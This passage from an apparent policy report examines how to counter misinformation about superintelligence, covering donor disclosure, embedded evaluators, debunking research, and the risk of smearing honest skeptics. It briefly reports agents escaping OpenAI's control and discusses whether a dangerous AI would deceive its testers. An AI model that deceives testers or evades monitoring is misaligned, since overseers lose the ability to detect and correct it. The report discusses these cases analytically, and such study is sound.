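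Lawsuits may also discourage companies from publishing anything about their tests, since a company that reports little gives prosecutors few statements to challenge. The public would then lose some of the information it needs to judge the risk.

### Make political spenders name their donors

The law could also require the people behind a message to identify themselves, whether or not the message is true, so that judges don't have to decide any question about AI. The Campaign Legal Center recommends rules that make political money easier to trace and stronger enforcement of the requirement that outside groups spend independently of candidates. It ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections.

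Disclosure is the most realistic of these. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections, also upheld disclosure requirements by 8 votes to 1. The court reasoned that voters should be able to "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Two bills, the Disclose Act and the Honest Ads Act, would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors and would extend campaign finance rules to online political ads. The House has passed these measures several times, but they have not become law.

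The disclosure rules would apply to both sides. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First for relying on a dark-money group to fund its election work. The rules would help voters see who paid for an ad praising a candidate, but they might not cover an influencer paid to promote chip sales without mentioning an election. Knowing who funded a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false.

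### Let outsiders check what companies say

Outside evaluators, whom Baum did not propose, address a problem that his measures leave open. When a company says that its tests found nothing dangerous, a fact-checker cannot confirm it, and a court may need years to obtain the records. An evaluator who works inside the company and is allowed to publish can contradict a false claim while people are still deciding what to do about it.

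In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the testing nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

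These terms are much better than a company's word alone, but they have weaknesses. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have the government's authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A scope agreed with the company can leave out whatever the company least wants examined. A delay of a few weeks could give a misleading claim time to influence a vote in Congress.

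Evaluators may also miss problems that the company misses. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it only learned that it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's monitoring might not have known any sooner, though a good one might have warned that the monitoring was poor. The agreements are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make companies' statements more accurate. They also cover only what companies say about their own models, so they can't settle general claims about superintelligence.

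### The measures compared

| Measure | Target | Evidence that it works | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief prominent voices | Scholars, journalists and celebrities, especially the undecided | A comparison with weather presenters, without measured results | The briefing presents one side's guesses as facts |
| Impose reputational costs | People who repeat claims already shown to be false | Two field experiments with politicians, one in the US and one in Italy | Speakers become vague, or critics attack the person instead of the claim |
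| Press companies through staff and the public | AI companies | Google's Project Maven; the July 2026 letter is only indirect evidence | Companies approve a vague message and gain a better reputation than they deserve |
| Steer reporters to open questions | News media | An experiment on fact-checking, which is a related but different practice | Reporters stop covering a question that is still open |
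| Sue over deception | Companies' statements about their products and tests | The tobacco verdict; no ruling yet against an AI company | The verdict comes too late, or companies publish less |
| Require disclosure of donors | Groups that spend money on elections | Strong legal support, but no test of its effect on claims about AI | Money moves to messages that the rules don't cover |
| Give evaluators access and the right to publish | Companies' claims about their own models | None yet; the agreements date from October and November 2026 | The company limits the scope, redacts findings or delays them |

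## How to correct false claims that have spread

Baum suggested four ways to correct a false claim about superintelligence: explaining in detail why it is wrong, publicizing what experts agree on, affirming the listener's values, and warning people before they hear it. He took these methods from research on climate change, health and politics. Psychologists have learned much more about them since 2018, and some of his advice is now out of date.

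Most of the newer evidence also comes from other subjects, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork. Hoes and Gilardi tested messages about AI, but their participants read news headlines that weren't meant to correct anything they already believed.

### Whether corrections backfire

In the story about the fire, people kept using a claim they knew was false. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. Baum also warned of a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. A person who hears "X is false" may remember X and forget that it was false, especially if they are old or paying little attention. Baum therefore advised against "X is false" messages in general.

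Later experiments mostly failed to find this effect. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, cites work by Briony Swire-Thompson and others in which exhaustive attempts to make corrections backfire through familiarity alone failed. Researchers had also feared that corrections would backfire when they challenged people's politics. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, among others, looked for this in conditions that should have favored it and didn't find it. Swire-Thompson, Wood and Porter all helped write the handbook, so it isn't an independent assessment of their work. The handbook mentions exceptions, such as Republicans reading about measures to limit climate change, but says that nobody can reliably predict when a correction will backfire.

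Fear that a correction will backfire is therefore a poor reason to leave a false claim alone. A better reason is that hardly anyone has heard it. Correcting an obscure claim publicizes it and lets the person who made it choose what gets discussed.

### Explain the error in detail

Baum was still right to advise against bare denials, because they don't replace the false explanation. People who learned that there had been no volatile chemicals had no other explanation for the fire, so they kept using the old one. A correction works better if it supplies another cause, such as arson. It should also explain why the false claim seemed believable and how people know it is wrong.

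Teachers have used such detailed refutations for years. Baum cited a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that these refutations were the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. They need an attentive audience, so he thought they suited scholars and students better than people watching a television interview.

van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviewed the newer evidence for the American Psychological Association. They conclude that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they give detailed reasons. Fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. One correction was still partly effective after two years, but people usually forget corrections, so somebody has to repeat them.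 Many corrections also never reach the people who need them, because those inclined to believe a claim tend to avoid its refutation.

Corrections change beliefs more easily than they change decisions. In polarized countries such as the United States, people say they would still vote for a politician they like after learning that most of the politician's statements are false. A senator who misdescribes an AI bill may not lose any votes, even if a correction convinces voters that the description was wrong.

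Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who saw fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The team also tested gentler versions, including fact-checks that emphasized the claim instead of the person who made it, but these did no better. When the team questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

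### Publicize what experts agree on

Companies that manufacture doubt try to make experts look divided, and news articles that give both sides equal weight help them. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found that such articles about climate change lowered readers' estimates of how many climate scientists agree, though the result was only just statistically significant. The articles had no clear effect on readers' own acceptance of global warming or support for policies against it.

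In 2018, Baum cited studies in which people who learned of the scientific consensus became more likely to accept climate science and to support cutting emissions. The largest test since then, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), is less encouraging about support for policy. It recruited 10,527 people online. Before the experiment, 72% underestimated the consensus, and the average underestimate across the whole sample was 12 percentage points. Some participants then read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, while a control group read something else.

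The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would rank above, which would be 50% if the message had no effect.

| What people reported | Effect (d) | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| How many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% of the control group |
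| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02, probably no effect | 51% |

People who saw the message learned what scientists think, but their own views barely changed. The message worked at least as well on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had underestimated the consensus by more. Two thirds of the sample had university degrees, so the results may differ for the general public.

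Another group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, which had no additional effect. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that most people already knew roughly how many scientists held this view, or that 88% isn't enough agreement to persuade anyone. If 88% is too low, researchers' views on AI risk can't support a consensus message, because they are much more divided.

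Baum wanted experts on superintelligence to work towards a consensus through research, starting with easy questions such as whether anyone is trying to build AGI. Meanwhile, a speaker can cite the surveys to rebut the claim that no serious researcher is worried. Judging by the climate experiments, this would give the audience a more accurate picture of expert opinion but do little to change their own opinions.

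### Affirm the listener's values

People resist information that threatens something they care about, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Baum thought that the idea of superintelligence threatens people's belief that humans are in control, and that it may also threaten their self-worth, since it is hard to feel capable if machines will soon do everything better. He proposed reassuring people as well, for example by telling AI researchers that their work is impressive and important before explaining why superintelligence is possible. For people who already fear catastrophes, he recommended agreeing that such risks matter before explaining why superintelligence may not be a large one.

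The evidence for this is mixed. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) reports that people who complete a self-affirming task accept corrections more readily, even when the false belief is part of their identity. But in experiments on political attitudes, such tasks have consistently had little effect. They also differ from what Baum proposed, because they involve people thinking about their own values, whereas a compliment from a speaker is closer to a friendly tone. In the evidence that van der Linden and colleagues reviewed, corrections worked equally well whether their tone was affirming, neutral or rude. Politeness probably won't make a correction more convincing, though there are other good reasons for it.

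Baum also suggested changing people's motives. If AI researchers avoid the subject of superintelligence because it could hurt their reputations and funding, conferences and funders could reward those who take it seriously. This is poor advice, even if superintelligence is possible, because a view that people are paid to express is weak evidence, whether they express belief or doubt. A funder can avoid the problem by supporting research on the question whatever answer the researchers reach.

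He also hoped to keep AI out of party politics, and noted that members of both parties had sponsored early American bills on AI in 2017 and 2018. The parties still don't divide neatly over AI. For example, Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI within weeks of the Trump administration's memes against effective altruists. A speaker who wants both parties to listen should avoid treating doubt about AI risk as a sign of party membership.

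### Warn people in advance

Inoculation, a term borrowed from medicine, means warning people that someone may try to mislead them, showing them a weak version of the false claim and refuting it, so that they recognize the full version later. Baum's example was telling people about AGI projects before they heard the false claim that there were none.

Inoculation can also target a technique instead of a single claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to make it look as if scientists disagreed. They were then harder to mislead with the same technique about climate change. Targeting a technique suits AI better in one respect, because nobody has to predict the exact claim. A speaker could explain, for instance, how a company can find one reassuring expert among ten and put that expert on television.

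*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found in five experiments with 11,759 people that the protection from inoculation fades. In the first experiment, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about global warming. The petition lowered the average estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80% among people who had not been inoculated, while the estimate rose from 85% to 92% among people who had just read an inoculating text. The second experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread misinformation to learn how it works.

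| Method | Effect at once (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, uncertain | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The other three experiments tested a short video about emotional language, and its effect could also last a month. People's memory of the lesson was a better predictor of how long it protected them than their motivation to resist. Rereading the text after about a week improved people's memory of it, but the advantage over those who had read it only once could have been due to chance.

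The text may be less effective for AI than it was for climate change. There it was used to defend a very strong consensus, and readers' estimates of that consensus rose, presumably because they also learned the true figure from it.

A more serious worry is that inoculation may only make people suspicious. Suppose someone reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and five of the false. After a useful lesson, they might still believe eight true headlines but only three false ones. A harmful lesson might also reduce the false headlines they believe to three, but reduce the true ones to six. They would then doubt all headlines more without being any better at telling true from false.

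Two analyses that separated these two effects reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people, and includes media literacy training as well as inoculation. It found that people became more ready to call things false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their judgment.

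Two other studies support inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) combined 42 studies and found that inoculated people considered misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and real information slightly more credible (d = 0.20), though their willingness to share misinformation barely changed. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) found that a message encouraging people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at spotting false arguments against climate action and no worse at recognizing true statements.

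The favorable findings are not all independent. The psychologist Sander van der Linden, who has tested inoculation since at least 2017, worked on the reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues, the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, and the statement for the American Psychological Association. Some of the people who ran the experiments worked for Jigsaw, a part of Google. These ties don't make the results wrong. But until the disagreement is resolved, anyone who warns the public about paid skeptics should assume that honest skeptics may lose some credibility too. A warning about one false claim, with the evidence against it, probably harms them less than a general warning that companies buy experts.

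### Pinker's claim that nobody was building AGI

In February 2018 Steven Pinker wrote in Popular Science that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI". He called such a project "commercially dubious" and the concept "barely coherent". *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* uses his claim that there were no such projects as its main example of a clearly false statement. MicroPsi, one of the AGI projects in Baum's 2017 survey, was at Harvard, Pinker's university.

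Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend that a correction begin with the fact, warn that a false claim is coming, state the claim once, explain how it misleads and end with the fact. For a general audience, this might read:

1. Fact: For years, dozens of teams around the world have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about many different subjects.
2. Warning: You may come across a mistaken statement from 2018 that there were no such projects.
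3. Fallacy: The man who wrote it said he didn't know of any. But you can't conclude that something doesn't exist because you haven't heard of it. The mistake was easy to make, since most AI researchers then worked on systems for particular tasks.
4. Fact: A survey in 2017 had already found 45 projects. They included DeepMind, which Google had bought for £400 million, and OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion. Both said that they were working on AGI.

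This version leaves out Pinker's name, which the audience doesn't need, and his motive. Baum suggested that an inoculation might explain why people make such claims, but his explanation of Pinker's motive was another critic's guess. Who gives the correction may matter more than either omission, because audiences seem to care more about whether they trust the speaker than about the speaker's expertise. An engineer at an AI company would know the subject well, but some listeners would take the correction for an advertisement.

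An expert will look for weak points, so a version for experts has to deal with them:

By February 2018, several organizations were openly trying to build AGI, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Pinker wrote that month that he knew of no such projects, and argued that AGI was commercially dubious and barely coherent. Even if he was right about both, people could still have been trying to build it, just as alchemists tried for centuries to make gold. Baum's 2017 survey counted 45 AGI projects. Some are debatable, such as the Human Brain Project, which was simulating the brain and did not describe itself as an AGI project. But even without the debatable cases, DeepMind and OpenAI remain, and either one is enough to show that the claim was false.

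Both versions correct only the claim that there were no projects. Baum also rejected Pinker's remark about coherence, because AGI has its own research journal and professional society. But a field can have both and still be confused about its subject, so that part of Pinker's statement is better treated as an opinion. The existence of the projects also doesn't show that any of them will succeed or that success would be dangerous. Those conclusions are unsettled, so neither belongs in the correction.

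The order of the steps matters less than it seemed to in 2020. Van der Linden and colleagues report that corrections work equally well whether they begin with the fact or with the false claim. It matters more to check whether the correction has replaced the old belief. A listener may agree that AGI projects exist and still think of AGI as something nobody works on. An indirect question, such as which companies a law on AGI would affect, can reveal this. If the listener answers "none", the old claim is still influencing them.

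In 2026 hardly anyone needs this particular correction, because Meta and others say openly that they are pursuing superintelligence.

### A claim that experts still dispute

The same method fails when nobody knows the truth. In the dispute between Ben Goertzel and Nick Bostrom over whether testers would catch a dangerous AI, someone on either side could write a correction of the other in the recommended order:

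| Step | "Correcting" Goertzel | "Correcting" Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A dangerous AI will be able to deceive its testers before they notice a problem. | A dangerous AI will give itself away while it is too weak to deceive anyone. |
| Warning | Some people wrongly claim that tests will catch it. | Some people wrongly claim that it will fool the tests. |
| Fallacy | They assume that it will misbehave before it learns to hide its misbehavior. | They assume that it will learn to hide its misbehavior before it ever misbehaves. |
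| Fact | A safe result may therefore mean nothing. | Careful testing can therefore keep us safe. |

The two corrections are equally fluent, and a reader couldn't tell from them which side is right. Both may be wrong as general rules because, as Baum pointed out, some systems might deceive their testers and others might not. Each "fallacy" is an assumption about which ability an AI will acquire first, not an error of reasoning, and only evidence about real systems can show whether it is correct.

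The method still fails if the correction opens more cautiously, with "A dangerous AI might deceive its testers." Goertzel could agree with that sentence and still think such deception unlikely, so it wouldn't correct anything. Nor can the speaker begin by explaining why the claim is false, as Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest when the facts are too complicated to summarize, because the speaker doesn't know that it is false.

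People can still correct false statements about the dispute. If an executive tells a senator that research has proved that testing will catch any dangerous AI, someone can begin a correction by saying that researchers disagree about this. They can then explain that a test only shows how an AI behaved during the test, and describe what evidence would support each side. But cigarette makers also told the public that experts disagreed, so anyone who begins this way should be able to name informed people on both sides who have no financial interest in the answer.

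## How to protect honest disagreement

Talk of manufactured doubt can discredit people who honestly disagree. Once listeners know that companies pay for doubt, they can dismiss any skeptic as paid without considering the argument. Honest skeptics can't easily prove that nobody paid them, and some will decide to keep quiet. Their silence also harms people who worry about AI, who can no longer tell whether a claim goes unchallenged because nobody has an objection or because nobody wants the trouble of raising one.

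### Baum's definition of misinformation

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* is open to this objection because Baum defines misinformation so broadly that one side of every open question counts as misinformed, even before anyone knows which side is wrong. One of his examples is John Searle's argument that an unconscious machine could not decide to attack anyone. Others reply that the danger depends on what an AI can do, and that it could harm people who were merely in its way. The philosopher David Chalmers did not consider the question entirely settled, but Baum still concluded that "there must be misinformation on one side or the other".

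One of his reasons is that a mistaken theory is by definition false information, however honestly people hold it. He also thinks countering a false belief is a similar challenge whether it spreads before or after experts agree. Finally, the stakes are high because developers who are wrong about whether tests will catch a deceptive AI may misjudge how dangerous their own system is, even if nobody could have corrected them.

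The high stakes are a good reason to study the question, but they don't help anyone decide whom to correct. The challenge is also different before experts agree, because a correction requires somebody who knows the answer, even if false beliefs may be just as stubborn then. The definition doesn't suit careful forecasts either. A person who gives catastrophe a 10% chance has not said whether it will happen, so neither outcome would show that the estimate was false.

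Suppose an unusually good judge picks the right side of an open dispute 70% of the time. If the judge calls the other side misinformed in ten unrelated disputes, about three accusations will be wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Baum's practice is safer than his definition of misinformation. He tries to stay "largely neutral" on open questions, recommends the usual methods of correction only for claims already clearly false, and says unresolved ones need research. Even his slogan against Steven Pinker responded to a clear error. But "misinformation" sounds like an accusation, and a reader who remembers only the definition could use it to justify damaging the reputation of anyone on the other side. It would be better to reserve the word for clearly false claims, much as Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that had been reasonable at the time.

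### When dissent harms inquiry

Philosophers of science have tried to identify harmful dissent without waiting to see who was right. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, begin with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. Most people feel that something is wrong with this offer, but it is hard to say what. Scientists often seek a particular result because an accepted theory predicts it. Many also want money or fame, which can help science by spreading researchers across rival approaches. Research by people who cared only about money or politics, and not about truth, would be a problem. But outsiders can rarely prove that someone has such motives, and some climate skeptics are sincere.

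The two philosophers therefore looked at what dissent does to research. In the late 1990s Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures rising sharply in the 20th century after centuries of smaller changes. Two critics from outside climate science blamed the shape on bad data and faulty statistics. Climate scientists found serious errors in the criticism, but in June 2005 Congressman Joe Barton used it to justify demanding a list of Mann's funding sources, his computer code and an account of his work for the IPCC. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann still had to hire lawyers and lost research time. The National Academy of Sciences later supported the graph, though with less confidence about temperatures before 1600.

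Dissent like this can slow research by forcing scientists to answer the same refuted objections repeatedly. It can also frighten them away from a subject or from strong conclusions, though the evidence for this is weaker. IPCC reports have tended to underestimate emissions and sea level rise, and a few scientists have admitted softening their claims to avoid attack, but scientists are also cautious by habit.

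Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research protects producers from needless costs by exposing the public to more danger.
4. The costs and the danger fall largely on different people.

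Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone estrogen, illustrates the reasoning. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen, although experts in the field had advised using animals that do respond. Anyone can check which rats a study used without knowing the researchers' motives.

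The four conditions are meant to be sufficient together but not necessary, so dissent that fails one of them may still be harmful. Biddle and Leuschner also limit their claim to societies like ours, where think tanks and newspapers can make bad research influential. A later paper, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, reduces the essentials to two, skewed science and effective publicity.

### The case against policing dissent

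In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), two other philosophers, de Melo-Martín and Intemann, argued that the criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that the usual ways of fighting it could make matters worse. According to Katherine Furman's review, also called *The Fight against Doubt*, they found that each simple test also excludes good science, including tests based on financial interests, bad faith or missing credentials. A ban on financial interests, for example, would exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccines who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC who had investments in alternative energy.

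Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) describes problems with the four conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, do great harm, but their claims hurt drug companies instead of protecting them, so the condition about producers doesn't cover either case. Opponents may also disagree about whether anyone has violated a standard. In the hockey stick dispute, for example, the critics discarded a pattern as noise, but Mann considered it a real sign of warming.

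An unreliable test for paid skeptics does the most damage when most skeptics are honest. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 50 of 1,000 people who publicly doubt AI risk secretly take money for it. A test based on their politics and financial ties might catch 40 of the 50, but if it also flagged a fifth of the honest skeptics, it would accuse 190 innocent people, and more than four in five accusations would be false. If accusers instead waited for evidence such as a contract or a tracked link, they might catch only 25 of the 50 but wrongly accuse just 1% of the honest skeptics. About 10 innocent people would still be accused, but most of the accusations would be true.

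*Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls the targeting of dissent "both misguided and dangerous". It can discourage good work. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that challenged a central belief of conservation biology. *The Science Police*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that a reviewer argued that the paper's "large policy implications", and the way the media might interpret it, raised the bar for acceptance. If reviewers regularly demand more of inconvenient findings, fewer will be published, and the published research will look more unanimous than it should. That would mislead readers in the same way as a propagandist who shares only three of twenty studies, even if every reviewer meant well.

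People can also accuse allies of bad faith. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he criticized anti-smoking groups for inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that people called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a discussion list. This is his own account, but accusing him of taking money would not have answered his criticism.

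De Melo-Martín and Intemann think the real problem is damaged trust and hidden disagreements about values. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism and turned to dissenters. Furman reports that 330,000 people died avoidably as a result. Without that mistrust, the dissenters might have had no influence on policy. Values matter too. De Melo-Martín (2021) explains in *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg* that a parent may accept that vaccines benefit the public and still fear a rare injury to their own child, so more statistics about public health won't address that fear.

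This is a good account of Mbeki's mistake, but it fits tobacco less well. Many smokers trusted the cigarette makers too much, and only evidence of the deceit could correct that. Furman adds that laypeople often can't see the value judgments in technical work. An economist calculating a price index, for instance, has to decide how much weight to give different kinds of households, and few people without training would notice that this is partly a question of values.

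Miller still defends the idea of a test. He would call dissent inappropriate if it came from a politically illegitimate process, if it distributed the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence made some results almost impossible to reach. His example of the last fault is an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybugs. After eight days, nearly all the ladybugs that had eaten it were dead. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Others can check for this fault, as they can for the choice of rat. Fairness and legitimacy are harder to judge, and people who disagree about a risk will often disagree about them too. Miller concedes that targeting bad dissent may not always be advisable.

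### What the debate means for AI

The philosophers were mostly thinking of subjects such as vaccines and climate change, where the core science is settled. There is no such consensus about superintelligence, so it isn't clear who is dissenting. Skeptics are the dissenters if the hypothesis is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But Baum also considers it possible that a well-designed superintelligence would save humanity from other catastrophes, and under that hypothesis the dissenters are those who want to stop anyone from building it. Wrongly rejecting either hypothesis could be disastrous. We can't use the four conditions to tell which side is harming inquiry until somebody has decided which hypothesis deserves protection, which is itself in dispute.

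Two of the conditions are also hard to meet. Forecasters of superintelligence have few established standards to violate, and neither risk falls only on companies or only on the public. Extinction would kill the developers too, and a needless pause would hurt patients waiting for a cure as well as shareholders.

The conditions work better for narrow claims about existing systems. Suppose a company announces that its medical chatbot passed a safety test, but leaves out that it had failed the same test four times. A wrong answer could kill someone, and omitting failed runs violates an ordinary research standard. The company also avoids an expensive delay by exposing patients to a danger it mostly doesn't share. Critics can say all this without claiming to know whether superintelligence is dangerous.

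De Melo-Martín and Intemann's advice about values is also useful here. Two people may agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to pause its development. One may think no company has the right to take that gamble with everyone's lives, while the other thinks first of the people AI might cure. Better evidence about the 5% would not settle their argument, and if either accused the other of taking money, they would never get to discuss the values that divide them.

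Their objection is much weaker against exposing hidden campaigns. Investigators who trace a fake account to its operator don't have to judge whether its posts are reasonable. Showing that "John Doomer" was a fake, for example, doesn't require deciding whether AI is dangerous.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was behind some of its critics. It sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that one went to the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Encode received another, and *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI also sent one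 to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally.

Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena from OpenAI while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and he kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill. OpenAI asked for documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and for communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reports that Calvin said none existed.

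The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* summarizes how Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that companies routinely use sheriffs to deliver subpoenas. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The conflict with Musk was real. In April 2026, Kwon asked two state attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

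It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funds its critics. Critics of Leading the Future ask the same about that group, and a rival might pay for attacks on OpenAI. But the company went far beyond that question when it demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a digest of press reports, says that six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit and some had trouble getting insurance afterwards. The subpoenas don't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a demand that a large company can send at little expense may occupy a one-person nonprofit for weeks, much as Barton's letters occupied Mann.

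### Claims of Chinese influence

In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data center. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). A retraction rarely reaches everyone who heard the accusation, and the protesters had to defend their loyalty when they wanted to talk about the data center.

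Better evidence of foreign activity comes from Alethea, a company that tracks influence campaigns. It found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media and accounts spreading criticism of American data centers, as well as fake pages apparently run from Bangladesh. But Richards notes that most of the material repeated accurate American journalism, such as thermal images first broadcast by PBS, and was often aimed at audiences outside the United States. Alethea warned that the activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition", yet told Richards that it had not tried to measure any effect. Its findings show that foreign governments like this criticism, but not that those governments caused it or that anyone paid the protesters in Utah.

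Federal officials took up the accusation too. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to block American AI infrastructure. He named Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and claimed that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network of nonprofits. Investigators can at least test a claim that specific. President Trump was much less specific on September 14, when he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. In another post he called people who say that AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

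Two days after Trump's first post, the Justice Department warned of "criminal liability" for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" without notifying the government. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the warning covered "any public activity", including demonstrations. The warning named no particular protests, but Klippenstein inferred from its timing that it was aimed at opponents of AI.

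A government has good reason to require people who work for a foreign power to say so. But someone can further a foreign power's goals without working for it or knowing what those goals are. If China would like America to build fewer data centers, everyone who opposes one furthers a Chinese goal, including a farmer worried about water. If that counted as working for China, then everyone who supports selling chips to China would count as working for Nvidia. Most of the people accused in these cases fear AI or its data centers, but the same argument can be used just as easily against honest skeptics of AI risk.

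### Working rules

Anyone who suspects that a doubt or fear is manufactured can avoid most of these mistakes by following five rules, though each has a drawback.

Accusations of manufactured doubt should target campaigns rather than opinions. Evidence can confirm or refute the claim that Build American AI offered influencers money to talk about China, but not the claim that "people who play down AI risk are shills", which insults everyone who holds that view. This approach will miss some politicized doubt, because an expert may shade an opinion to please a funder without there being a campaign to find.

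Accusers should publish their evidence of payment along with the accusation. O'Leary had none to publish, while Philip Dowdell released the links he had used to trace Urban Legend's influencers. An accuser who can show only that several posts have a common source should claim only that. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* (2019) warns that false accusations of denial can erode the public's trust in scientists. But good evidence may arrive very late. Critics of the cigarette makers waited about forty years for the internal files, while people kept dying of lung cancer. Publishing documents can also lead to a source losing their job.

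Researchers should answer an argument before discussing who paid for it, since a payment doesn't make an argument wrong. Answering takes time, and a rich opponent can produce objections faster than researchers can answer them, as Mann discovered. Researchers can save time by publishing one thorough answer and referring people to it whenever someone raises the objection again. If a speaker keeps repeating the objection without addressing that answer, others have a fair reason to stop replying.

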